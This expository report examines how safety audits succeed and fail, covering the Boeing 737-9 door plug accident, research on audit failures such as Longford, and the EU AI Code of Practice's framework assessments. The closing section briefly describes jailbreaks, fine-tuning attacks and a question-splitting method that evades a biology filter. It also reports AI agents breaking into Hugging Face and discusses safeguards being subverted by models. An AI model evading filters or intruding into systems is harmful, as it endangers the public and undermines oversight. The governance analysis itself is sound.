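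New door workers learned mainly by watching colleagues do routine tasks, but door plugs were rarely opened. Between 2022 and September 2023, the Renton factory recorded opening them on only six aircraft, while building at least 30 a month. Investigators interviewed five door workers. One had 25 years' experience and knew how to open a plug, but was on leave when the accident aircraft's plug was opened. The other four had never opened one.

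Boeing's SMS had written plans for monitoring whether corrections worked, but the company was still connecting the SMS to the factory's quality system. The NTSB recommended that Boeing change its risk management process to identify the root causes of such problems and evaluate whether corrective actions are effective.

Such an evaluation would have been feasible. The quality inspector said someone should have checked whether the rivet repair required a removal and, if so, whether a removal record was attached. An auditor could make the same check on 100 past repairs that required opening or removing an accepted part, and count how many had no record. Repeating the count after each quality alert would show whether the alert had made any difference, much as Porter Airlines rechecked its flight data after changing its callouts.

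For rare errors with severe consequences, the frequency of missing records can be a better warning than the condition of the product. After the accident, airlines inspected nearly all the other 737-9s with door plugs and found the bolts in place on every one. An auditor who checked 50 finished aircraft for missing bolts would almost certainly have reported that the plugs were fine, even though the process meant to protect them was failing elsewhere in the factory.

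### Not finding, not fixing and recording a fix that did not work

The same accident contains three different failures, and each calls for a different remedy.

The FAA was mainly responsible for the failure to find the weakness. In the year to September 2023, its inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged breaches, none of which specifically referred to the removal instruction. Some may have involved removals under another heading, since 33 concerned control of the manufacturing process. But inspectors told investigators that they knew the instruction had a history of problems, and the FAA had dealt with the 16 compliance cases. The inspectors' individual knowledge did not affect what the FAA sent them to audit.

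The FAA planned its audits with a tool that rated the risk at each factory, using factors such as production volume, the number of models and the use of outside suppliers. Boeing's three main sites would always receive the highest rating on those factors alone. The rating could therefore help managers decide how often to audit Renton, but not what to examine there. None of the inspectors interviewed knew how the tool identified areas of risk, and the NTSB could not tell whether it used past audit results. The FAA also normally destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case, which made a problem that had lasted ten years look newer than it was. The NTSB concluded that the FAA's audit planning and records "lacked the functionality necessary" to identify repeated problems with the instruction, and it named ineffective audit planning as a contributing factor in the accident.

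In the last months before the accident, Boeing had found the weakness but not fixed it. In June 2023 it opened a formal risk assessment of removals because its data showed the same problems recurring. It was also assessing training, partly because experienced workers had warned that new colleagues needed more of it. Both assessments were unfinished when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Boeing issued its next revision of the removal instruction in June 2024, a year after opening the assessment of removals. Boeing had identified the right problem through its SMS and sent it to the right process, but the factory kept building aircraft under the old instruction while people worked on the problem.

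For most of the preceding decade, Boeing **recorded fixes that did not work**. It received a finding, took an action and obtained the FAA's acceptance, and then the problem returned. This is harder to spot than an overdue action because the file looks the same as one for a successful correction. Only a repeat finding or a new measurement of what was supposed to improve can distinguish the two. Boeing had many repeat findings but responded with more corrections of the same kind.

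More frequent audits help with the first of these failures. They do little for an assessment that is waiting for a decision, and they can produce more ineffective fixes if auditors count closed findings as successes. An unfinished assessment needs a deadline and a manager with the authority to slow the production line. Someone also needs to measure whether each fix worked and start again if it did not.

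### How employees understood the safety management system

In late February 2024, about seven weeks after the accident, an expert panel reported on Boeing's safety management. Congress had ordered the study in 2020 in response to the 737 Max crashes, and the panel began work in March 2023. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, focuses on the arrangement that lets Boeing employees approve some work on the FAA's behalf.

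The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with Boeing and FAA employees. The Boeing interviewees came from six locations and ranged from line workers to a member of the board.

It found that Boeing's SMS procedures reflected the ICAO and FAA frameworks, but that many employees did not know what the SMS was for or how it worked. The documents were complex and changed constantly. When Boeing revised its main SMS manual between 2022 and 2023, it described the changes only as "Major Rewrite". The company counted how many people completed SMS training but did not measure whether they had learned anything, and employees and some managers knew little about its safety metrics. Boeing had put most of its effort into safety risk management, and the other parts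 of the system, including safety assurance, were incomplete.

Accident investigators heard something similar on the factory floor, where none of the 15 production workers, managers and contractors they asked could explain what a safety management system (SMS) was.

Employees' inability to define a safety management system (SMS) is weak evidence of danger by itself, since a mechanic can work safely without knowing the definition. The panel's findings on reporting matter more. Employees were unsure which reporting system to use and doubted that Speak Up, the company's main one, was anonymous. They preferred to tell their managers, but concerns raised this way were not consistently entered into the SMS. In some cases a manager who decided an employee's pay might also investigate that employee's report. The safety data that senior managers reviewed could therefore have lacked many of the workers'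 concerns.

The panel's evidence was mostly qualitative, and some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel also focused on delegated approvals rather than production, although the same safety management system covered both. The NTSB planned a broader survey of Boeing staff but abandoned it after a seven-week strike, because the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023. It declined to reach a conclusion about the safety culture in which workers built the aircraft.

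The FAA had accepted this SMS in December 2020. The inspector who advised Boeing on it said the company had performed well and was working towards a mature programme, and that the FAA accepted the system because the necessary processes were in place. Because the SMS was voluntary, the FAA did not audit it and had no guidance for doing so. Boeing aimed to extend the system fully to the production line by 2025. In terms of the SM ICG evaluation tool, the FAA had good evidence that the system was "present" but much less evidence that it was "effective".

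### The FAA's production audit of 2024

After the accident, the FAA spent six weeks auditing 737 Max production. Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024) gives the results, first reported by the New York Times. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, or 37%. Boeing's supplier Spirit AeroSystems failed seven of 13, although FLYING's *FAA Boeing Audit Illuminates 737 Production Issues* reports six failures.

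Bovenizer (2024) reports in *FAA's 737 MAX audit fails more than a third of Boeing processes* that one of Boeing's failures involved the door plug. The auditors also found "vague and unclear" instructions and technicians who did not seem to know enough about the work. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, said the problems went beyond "paperwork issues" and included how workers managed tools and the order of their work.

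The figures suggest that a closer inspection could still find many problems at a factory the FAA had audited 76 times in the year to September 2023. They do not show that the factory had deteriorated, since the FAA described this audit as more thorough than its standard inspections. They are also not a defect rate for aircraft, because a failed audit could mean a trivial problem or a dangerous one. The FAA withheld details because of the continuing investigation.

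Boeing first responded with a memo to staff from Stan Deal, then head of its commercial aircraft division. Deal wrote that Boeing would work with employees who had violated procedures to make sure they understood their instructions (Fortune, 2024). That would help a mechanic who had misread a clear instruction, but the audit had found that some of the instructions were unclear.

### What Boeing and the FAA changed

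Boeing later revised the removal instruction, added training, and changed its computer system so that only people who had completed the training could create a removal record. This restriction should improve record quality, but it could also make it harder to create a record when no trained person is nearby, so Boeing needs to track removals that never enter the system. New door workers must now watch each listed task, perform it with help, and then perform it ten times under supervision.

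Boeing also stopped moving aircraft to the next position on the 737 line while specified work was unfinished, unless staff had assessed the risk and planned how to manage it. It worked with the FAA to refine six measures of the factory's health, including employee proficiency and hours of rework per aircraft, so that they focused more on risk than on output.

The strongest safeguard may be a change to the plug itself, because it does not depend on anyone remembering to make a record. Boeing and Spirit designed two extra devices that hold the plug down even if all four bolts are missing, and workers cannot install the wall panels until the devices are engaged. The bolts will also hang from cords when someone removes them, so workers can easily see that they are not in place. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start fitting the new design to new aircraft in 2026, once the FAA had certified it.

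The FAA stopped Boeing from expanding 737 Max production, put more inspectors in the factories and began hiring more than 15 others. FAA leaders met with Boeing weekly to review progress. The FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) and said it was tracking each one to completion. Of these, 44 were addressed to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. In April 2024 the FAA also extended the SMS duties in 14 CFR Part 5 to manufacturers. Boeing must comply by 2027, and its SMS will then come under formal FAA oversight for the first time.

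In a statement CBS News reported in June 2025, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the accident was preventable because the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA.

### The position in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the FAA had restored Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates, the documents that clear individual aircraft to fly, for new 737 Max and 787 jets. The decision followed an eight-month review of the company's production and quality systems (Walsh, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, 2026). The restored authority covers all new aircraft of both types (Scripps News, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes*, 2026).

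Boeing is also opening another 737 assembly line, the North Line. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that the line passed an important regulatory step in November but must complete an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft. The audit is timely because Boeing failed to assess a similar change in 2022, when it rebuilt its workforce.

In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, citing the door plug accident among its reasons, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). An October 2024 audit by the same office had found much the same weaknesses in the FAA's audit planning as the accident investigators did. The FAA promised corrections at the time, with target dates running to March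 2028.

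## Studies of what safety audits find and miss

Boeing's auditors reported the same weakness for years before the door plug accident, but one factory's record cannot show how audits usually turn out. Researchers have rarely studied safety audits, although almost every dangerous industry relies on them. Ben Hutchinson, a safety professional who took up the subject for a doctorate, said in the 2025 podcast interview *Audits, Culture, and the Reality of Workplace Safety* that there is much more research on financial audits.

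Hutchinson's research on audits grew out of a complaint about an outside auditor, who had spent a few hours at an organisation, spoken to fewer than five people and announced that it had a problem with its culture. Hutchinson also conducts audits, and calls the first of the resulting papers "friendly fire".

### What auditors ask organisations to fix

In *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson and the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae examined 327 corrective actions, the steps meant to fix what auditors had found, from one large organisation's internal audit reports. Hutchinson discussed the results on the podcast The Safety of Work, which summarises them as a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety.

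Hutchinson told Kell that many of the recommendations were superficial. Even audits of the most serious risks almost never dealt directly with the hazard. For the risk of a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, auditors examined the vehicle management plan rather than how drivers and pedestrians moved around each other on the site. For falls, they examined the permits for working at height. These documents can all be in order while people are still exposed to the hazards.

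The evidence comes from one organisation, and audits elsewhere may be better. Some auditors also told Hutchinson that watching people work is the job of inspections, not audits. That division is sensible if the inspections take place and managers understand the arrangement. Hutchinson suggests asking board members what they think their audits do. Those who say that auditors check compliance with the documented system are probably right. If any believe that auditors also test whether the most important safeguards work, someone needs to find out whether that is true, because those safeguards may be going untested.

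### Why auditors stop at the documents

Auditors often have little time and little knowledge of the work. Some told Hutchinson that they felt powerless because they had only two days to audit operations they did not know well. An outsider can read a plan and check its signatures in two days, but needs longer to learn how a crew behaves at night in bad weather.

The organisation also influences what the auditor sees. The auditors Hutchinson interviewed spoke of "safety theatre", in which companies choose what to show them, and some sites stop work on the day of the visit. Auditors said they sometimes had to accept that a site technically had what they were looking for, even when they knew something was wrong. Kell, who used to run a construction company, remembers a site team proudly presenting its folders of safety paperwork while the deck outside had an open edge with no handrail.

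Many safety documents also serve to let work go ahead, and Hutchinson calls these "enabling devices". For example, a builder may not be allowed to start on a site until the client has received an emergency response plan. Work can then start whether the builder thought carefully about fires and collapsed trenches or copied the last plan. Companies use audits in much the same way, to reassure clients and other outsiders. The people exposed to the danger almost never deal with the audits.

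*Weighing the pig never made it heavier*, an article on safety audits in South Australia, criticises paperwork done for its own sake, the scoring of audits, and auditors who lack independence or competence. Scoring is especially harmful when managers' rewards depend on the result, because they then gain more from disputing the score than from discussing the faults.

Some findings are also much easier to close than others. Suppose an auditor visits a warehouse where forklifts and pedestrians share an aisle. If the auditor finds that the traffic plan is out of date, the safety adviser can issue a new version within days. If the auditor finds that people walk behind reversing forklifts, the warehouse may need barriers and a new layout, and could lose storage space. A company that measures itself by the percentage of actions closed on time will look better if its auditors write the first kind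 of finding. Auditors can come to favor such findings without anyone being dishonest, because they learn which recommendations managers readily accept, and managers learn that a revised document satisfies the auditor.

### When paperwork reveals a real fault

Defenders of audits can reply that paperwork errors often lead auditors to real ones. At Boeing, the missing removal record was the clearest sign that nobody had inspected the door plug. A gap in a maintenance log may mean that a mechanic forgot to record a job or never did it, so an auditor who notices the gap has good reason to inspect the aircraft.

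The argument is stronger for some documents than for others. Maintenance logs, removal records and alarm histories are by-products of the work, so gaps in them are some evidence of what people did. A plan or policy is written before the work starts, so its quality is very weak evidence of what happened afterwards. For example, there can be many near misses even when the traffic plan is flawless.

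Preparing for an audit can also improve an organisation. Kell's present company spent three months preparing for an audit against ISO 27001, the information security standard, and Kell says this greatly strengthened its security. Hutchinson now thinks audits probably do more good than harm overall, although the benefits may not be the ones people expect. Hutchinson also thinks auditors are very good at checking whether a plan exists and has been signed recently.

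So the defence works when the auditor uses the records as a lead and checks the work itself. Auditors seldom did this in the reports that *Audit masquerade* draws on, and a corrective action can even remove the clue that something is wrong. If an organisation responds to a gap in the log by filling it in, the next auditor will find a complete log and have no reason to inspect the machine.

### How accident investigators describe failed audits

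In a second study, *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) analysed 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for counterfactual statements, in which investigators describe something that could have happened but did not, such as an audit revealing a fault in time. From these they worked out what investigators expect of a good audit and how the actual audits fell short. They identified nine kinds of failure in four groups.

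A corroding refinery pipe can illustrate all four groups. In the first, auditors misjudge how serious a threat is, for example by recording the thinning pipe as a minor defect. In the second, people know about the problem but do not act as it gets worse, so three audits in a row mention the corrosion and nobody replaces the pipe. In the third, people are confused about what the audit is for. Managers may assume that the auditors checked the pipes, while the auditors assume that the inspection department did.

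The fourth group covers failures of attention, in which auditors concentrate on lesser hazards, or on paperwork at the expense of operations. For example, they may confirm that every inspection report is signed without noticing that a corroded pipe is missing from the inspection list. This group includes what Hutchinson and colleagues call "failing silently", when auditors miss a threat and also praise the organisation's performance. That can be worse than no audit, because managers who have just received good news have less reason to look for trouble.

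### The audit before the Longford explosion

The best-known example of a silent failure is Esso's gas plant at Longford in Victoria, Australia. On 25 September 1998, pumps stopped and cut off the flow of hot oil to a heat exchanger, while cold liquid kept running through it. The cold made the metal brittle, and the vessel fractured when hot oil flowed back in. Explosions and a fire killed two employees and injured eight, and Victoria did not regain its full gas supply until 14 October, according to The Chemical Engineer's *20 years on from Australia’s infamous gas explosion, what have we learned*. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* estimates that the accident affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about $1.3 billion.

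Months before the Longford explosion, auditors praised Esso's safety management system, the Operations Integrity Management System (OIMS). In *Lessons from Longford*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, an expert witness at the public inquiry, lists deficient auditing among the organisational failures behind the explosion, along with missed warning signs and too little attention to hazards.

The Royal Commission concluded that Esso had not properly trained its operators or given supervisors and managers the knowledge to deal with the dangers of a pump shutdown. A former plant manager maintained that operators understood the hazard of losing the hot oil. But Clarke (2000), in a summary of the accident's lessons for the mining industry, notes that neither the operators' statements nor their actions that day supported this. Clarke also writes that staff commonly ignored alarms, did not report process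 upsets, changed settings without checking first, and handed over poorly between shifts.

Because these habits were common, auditors had a good chance of seeing them before the explosion. They could have sat in the control room for a few shifts and counted unanswered alarms, or asked five operators what would happen to the heat exchanger if the hot oil stopped. Neither test requires much engineering knowledge. An auditor who read only the OIMS documents would have learned that Esso had an elaborate system, but not that operators had these habits.

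Clarke adds that OIMS had become an end in itself. People at Esso equated improving the system with improving safety, and critics argued that the effort drew attention away from more obvious safeguards. A company in that position can easily mistake a good audit of the system for evidence that the plant is safe.

### Why accident reports make audits look worse than they are

A Royal Commission investigated Longford because the plant exploded. If an auditor had noticed the unanswered alarms and managers had retrained the operators in time to prevent the explosion, there would have been no inquiry. Collections of accident reports therefore leave out the audits that prevented accidents.

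The distortion can be large. Imagine two groups of refineries that each start with 100 dangerous faults. Auditors find and managers fix 90 of the faults in the first group, but only ten in the second. If one in ten of the remaining faults causes an accident, investigators will write one report about the first group and nine about the second. Each report will describe a fault that remained after the audits, so someone who read only the reports could not tell that the first group's audits were nine times as successful. To work out how often audits fail, people would also need a count of the faults that auditors caught, and nobody keeps one.

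Investigators also choose what to write about. Hutchinson searched thousands of reports from around the world, including every investigation by the US Chemical Safety Board, and found only about 58 that used the word "audit". Hutchinson concedes that there is no way to tell whether audits were irrelevant to the other accidents or the investigators did not ask about them. Hopkins (2003) identifies self-interest, legal liability and the prevention of future accidents as the principles that guided what the parties to the Longford inquiry chose to emphasise. Someone who wants to prevent the next accident has reason to emphasise auditing, which managers can change, even if it contributed less than other causes.

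Hindsight adds a further bias. After an explosion, a comment about corrosion in an audit report looks like a warning that managers ignored, even though it may have been one of 200 comments, most of them about harmless problems. An investigator who writes that a better audit could have prevented the accident is making a judgement that nobody can test.

Because of these objections, the 44 reports can't be used to estimate reliably how often audits fail. The objections weaken the account of *how* audits fail much less. *Audit masquerade* used one organisation's routine audit reports, which were not selected because of a disaster, and found the same preference for documents over hazards. The auditors whom Hutchinson interviewed had good reason to defend their profession, but they were as critical of audits as anyone else. However, the same researcher led all this work and was prompted by a bad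 experience, so a replication by another team in another organisation would be valuable.

### Accident rates and safety management systems

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by comparing many organisations, whether or not they have had accidents. Thomas (2012), in *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems*, looked for such evidence for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). The review covers English-language articles in peer-reviewed journals from 1980 to 2012 that measured a safety-related outcome. Thomas searched seven databases, found 2,009 articles and kept 37. Three of those were about aviation and none were about railways.

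Thomas graded the 37 studies on a scale that Australia uses for medical research. The two highest grades went to one earlier systematic review and one randomised trial, and the trial did not measure whether safety had improved. Another 17 compared groups of organisations over the same period. Sixteen had the weakest design on the scale and took measurements only after the organisation had acted. Eighteen of the 37 relied entirely on people's reports about their own workplaces, often using one questionnaire to measure both the quality of the safety system and the safety of the work. A manager who is generally positive will rate both highly, which produces a correlation even if the system has no effect.

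Nineteen studies used objective measures, such as injury rates or observed behaviour, and most found some benefit. Two of them, covering manufacturing and chemical companies, found significantly lower accident rates at companies with a certified safety management system. These comparisons cannot rule out that companies seeking certification were safer to begin with.

Two of the studies looked at audits directly, and their findings conflict. Aksorn and Hadikusumo (2008) found that auditing was one of four activities associated with fewer accidents in Thai construction, along with incident investigation, subcontractor management and safety incentives. Hurst and colleagues (1996) used a standardised audit tool to assess safety management at hazardous industrial sites in Europe, and the results predicted neither injuries nor leaks of dangerous substances.

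The difference may lie in the kind of accident. Injuries are frequent on building sites, so auditors have plenty to notice and researchers have plenty to count. Major leaks and explosions are so rare that even a good audit tool might show no statistical relationship with them. Ordinary injuries are also a poor guide to catastrophes. Elliott and colleagues (2008) found no real relationship between everyday safety and rare, severe accidents across American industries, so an organisation that judges its audits by its injury rate may be misled. A frequent event is useful evidence about a rare one when the two share a cause, as long landings and runway overruns do. A cut finger in the hangar has little to do with either.

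Thomas concluded that safety management systems do appear to reduce accidents, especially where organisations put real effort into them, but that the research could not show which parts matter most. This gap matters because a useless audit can go unnoticed for decades. Thomas also notes that organisations keep adding activities to their safety systems and rarely remove any, so an activity that achieves nothing may take time from one that works. Some practitioners consider the gap harmless, arguing that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes either, and that common sense is enough to show that organisations should investigate accidents and check their own work. The comparison is weak because a parachute's success or failure, unlike an audit's, is obvious within minutes.

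In June 2026 the ATSB was still working on another study of the subject, *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*. It began the study after several aviation investigations found significant problems with how operators were using their systems. The study aims to document common deficiencies, which should help airlines see where these systems fail, but it is not designed to measure how many accidents the systems prevent.

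An airline can test its own auditors now, using data it already collects. Flight data show how many crews land from unstable approaches, and staff reports and maintenance records reveal other faults. The airline could list the serious problems it learned about from these sources over three years and count how many its auditors had also found. A low count would give managers less reason to rely on a clean audit report, but it would not prove that the audits were useless, since auditors may have found faults that the other sources missed.

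## The yearly framework assessment in the EU Code of Practice

Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to assessing their own frameworks at least once every 12 months. The assessment must cover adequacy and adherence. It does not cover effectiveness separately, although the Code requires developers to test their safeguards at other times.

The Code supplements the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced abilities. It presumes such a risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing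 is voluntary, but signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. The non-profit evaluator METR notes that companies that declined to sign, such as Meta, must show this in some other way.

The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on framework assessments. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text with a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting. They assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules for these companies.

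### When an assessment is due

Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to assess its framework every 12 months, counting from the day it places the model on the market. The Code is stricter on this point than ISO 9001 or the American rules for airlines, neither of which sets an interval. Because a signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before release, the framework will be more than a year old when the first yearly assessment is due, unless the signatory has revised it.

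The rule is unclear about which release date to count from, because it refers to "the model" and a developer may release several models a year under one framework. One assessment can cover them all, since it concerns the risks from all the signatory's models. It is also unclear whether an early assessment resets the deadline. A company that assesses its framework five months after a release could argue that the next assessment is due in month 17, but the wording, "starting from their placing of the model on the market", points to month 12. A cautious company would keep to the anniversary of its earliest release.

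A signatory must assess its framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. The Code gives three examples of such grounds.

A change in how the company develops models counts if the company can foresee that it will make the risk from at least one model unacceptable. A developer that plans to let AI agents run training experiments overnight without supervision would have to consider whether this would happen before starting. The provision works much like ICAO's element on the management of change.

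Serious incidents and near misses also count if they are likely to indicate an unacceptable risk, even when they involve another company's model that is similar to the signatory's. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act. Under Measure 1.3, other signatories with similar models had reason to ask whether it revealed a weakness in their own frameworks.

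Companies may disagree with the AI Office about what counts as a serious incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September 2026. The article adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Because near misses count under Measure 1.3, a company may need to assess its framework after an event it did not have to report.

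The Code's remaining example of a reason for an early assessment is a material change in the risk itself. Safeguards may have become, or be likely to become, materially less effective, or a model may have developed new abilities or tendencies. In each case the company decides whether the change is material, and the Code does not specify how many days it has to complete the early assessment.

### What the assessment must contain

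A signatory assesses adequacy by asking whether the processes and measures in its framework are appropriate for the risks from its models. It must consider how it develops, sells and uses the models now, and how it expects to do so over the next 12 months.

This look ahead is valuable because a company can replace its best model several times a year. A signatory can also check the accuracy of its past forecasts. The Code requires each framework to estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. If the framework estimated 2028 and the company exceeded that level in 2026, the assessors have good reason to distrust the company's other forecasts and the timetable for its safeguards.

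The adherence part must list every time since the last assessment that the company did not follow its framework, and explain why. It must also identify measures, including safeguards, that the company needs to put in place to keep following the framework. If the lapses or the missing measures create a risk of further lapses, the assessment must include remediation plans.

The duty to record reasons could prevent a superficial response such as Boeing's repeated reminders about removal records. But the Code does not require a remediation plan to name a responsible person or a completion date, both of which ICAO recommends for changes at an airline. It also does not require anyone to check that the plan worked. A repeated lapse should be listed in the next assessment, which may be a year away.

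After an assessment, the signatory must make any appropriate update to its framework "without undue delay". The update must keep the information current and the framework at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the text changed. If the signatory finds a fault but decides not to change the text, there will be no changelog entry.

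### Who carries out the assessment

Measure 1.3 doesn't specify who should assess the framework. Measure 8.1 describes a division of responsibility for risk, which the Code presumes to be sufficient if it is appropriate for the risks. Under this division, a board committee oversees risk management, and executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management, and must not also run research or products.

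The Code calls the remaining responsibility "assurance", which means telling the board or another independent body whether the company's processes and safeguards are adequate. The company gives this task to someone such as a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent and by outside parties "as appropriate". Measure 8.1 also mentions internal and external assurance providers, but only "if available", so a developer without an audit department does not automatically breach the Code.

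The arrangement resembles an airline's internal audit, but the Code has no equivalent of the accountable executive, who receives the findings and controls the budget. A developer's auditors report to the board, while the executives who could fund a better filter are also responsible for the products it would slow down. Measure 8.2 partly addresses this by requiring a developer's management bodies to oversee the money, staff and computing power available to people with risk responsibilities.

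The Code's wording on assurance covers adequacy but does not mention adherence. It connects to the framework assessment only by suggesting that a smaller company's board could meet its duty by approving that assessment. The Code suggests nothing similar for large developers, so their internal auditors may never examine the assessment, and the staff who wrote the framework may judge it themselves. ICAO's rule that auditors must be independent of the work they audit would not allow this self-assessment.

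The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. It compares the Code's approach with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a checklist.

### Where the Code covers effectiveness

Measure 1.3 mentions effectiveness only in its examples of grounds for an early assessment. The chapter's main requirements on effectiveness are in other measures. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples of such pressure are jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so that the model answers something it should refuse, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to remove its refusals.

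An appendix on testing requires the company's evaluations to consider how far the safeguards work as planned, how far people or models have circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. Checking for deactivation matters because a filter that somebody has switched off may still perform perfectly in a laboratory test. The more a company's case for releasing a model relies on a particular safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard.

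The results go into the model report, which Commitment 7 requires for each covered model. The report must justify the company's view that the risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also compare the risks with and without safeguards, and explain how the safeguards meet the robustness standard and what their limitations are. If safeguards differ between versions of a model, the report must describe the differences, which helps to show whether a safeguard runs everywhere it should.

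A signatory must update a model report if something materially undermines the report's justification. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed. Updating a model report therefore comes closer than the yearly assessment to checking whether safeguards work, and it usually happens more often.

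There are good arguments that a company has to use these test results in the yearly assessment, although no clause expressly requires it. The Code requires an "appropriate" assessment, and defines that word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. It is hard to judge whether a filter suits a risk without knowing how often the filter fails. Adequacy and adherence are also only the minimum content of the assessment, because the Code defines "including" and other forms of the word as introducing a minimum. If the framework commits the company to regular tests, the adherence part has to record any that the company skipped.

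On the other hand, the adequacy part concerns the processes and measures in the framework, and the framework may describe these only at a high level. A reviewer could compare that description with a list of risks and find that they match. The Code also allows signatories not to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, so a company could rely on pre-release tests. The stricter reading fits the Code's purpose better, and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of that purpose. Even so, a company that held a meeting, reviewed its documents and looked at no test results would not breach any express requirement of Measure 1.3.

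GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds a wider problem of the same kind, with current requirements leaving developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks. Evaluations have focused on the standard public version of a model and have covered other routes, such as programmes that give trusted users wider access, less consistently. The AI Office also has limited information about how companies monitor and respond to new findings, so it is harder to tell whether safeguards remain effective after release.

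### What the AI Office and the public receive

Under Measure 1.4, a signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to its framework, and to every update, within five business days of confirming it. A document is confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so the company has some control over when the five days begin.

Measure 1.4 covers the framework but not the assessment. If the assessment leads to an update, the AI Office will see the new text and the reasons for it in the changelog, but not necessarily the list of lapses. If there is no update, the company does not have to send anything under this measure.

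The AI Office can still ask signatories to demonstrate that they adhere to the Code. For this purpose, Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation. This duty should cover the framework assessment, because the Code's definition of mitigation includes the governance measures in Commitment 1, to which the assessment belongs. However, a company may wait to compile the material until the AI Office asks for it. The Code requires signatories to keep descriptions of tests and safeguards for at least ten years but, unlike the American rules for airlines, sets no period for records of the assessment.

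The publication requirement is more limited. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It does not mention framework assessments, so a signatory could lawfully publish neither the lapses it records nor its plans to address them.

The AI Act gives the AI Office powers that do not depend on the Code. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, lists three of them: demanding documents, running its own evaluations and requesting corrective measures. Lena argues that access to documents is not enough, because developers make judgements about safety, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, that they do not have to disclose as decisions.

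That criticism is only partly fair to the Code, which requires signatories to justify their criteria for acceptable risk and to describe how they decided to release a model. The criticism applies better to the framework assessment, where a company must record how it departed from its framework but has no explicit duty to explain why it judged the rest of the framework adequate.

### A filter that weakens five months after release

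Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March 2027. Before the release, testers disguised 1,000 dangerous biology questions, and the company's filter missed 20. In its framework, the company promises to run the filter on every route to the model and to test it each quarter against a fixed list of known attacks.

On 2 August, an outside evaluator reports a new method that splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces. The company repeats its test with this method, and the filter now misses 400 of the 1,000 questions. The evaluator has access to the model under the Code's post-release monitoring rules, so the company cannot normally delay publication of the finding by more than 30 business days.

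The filter has become materially less effective, which is one of the Code's grounds for an early framework assessment. The company can't wait for the anniversary in March 2028. The discovery also undermines the justification in the model report, so the company must repeat the full risk assessment and update that report. The table assumes that the company approves a revised framework on Friday 10 September.

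| Duty | Measure | Deadline in the Code | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the model or improve the safeguards, if the risk is no longer acceptable | 4.2 | Before proceeding with the model | From 2 August 2027 |
| Assess the framework early | 1.3 | No number of days | Grounds exist from 2 August |
| Update the model report | 7.6 | "Within a reasonable amount of time" | No fixed date |
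| Send the updated model report to the AI Office | 7.7 | Five business days after confirming it | Depends on the update |
| Revise the framework where appropriate | 1.3 | Without undue delay after the assessment | Approved on 10 September |
| Send the revised framework to the AI Office | 1.4 | Five business days after confirming it | By 17 September |
| Carry out the ordinary yearly assessment | 1.3 | 12 months after release | By 1 March 2028 |

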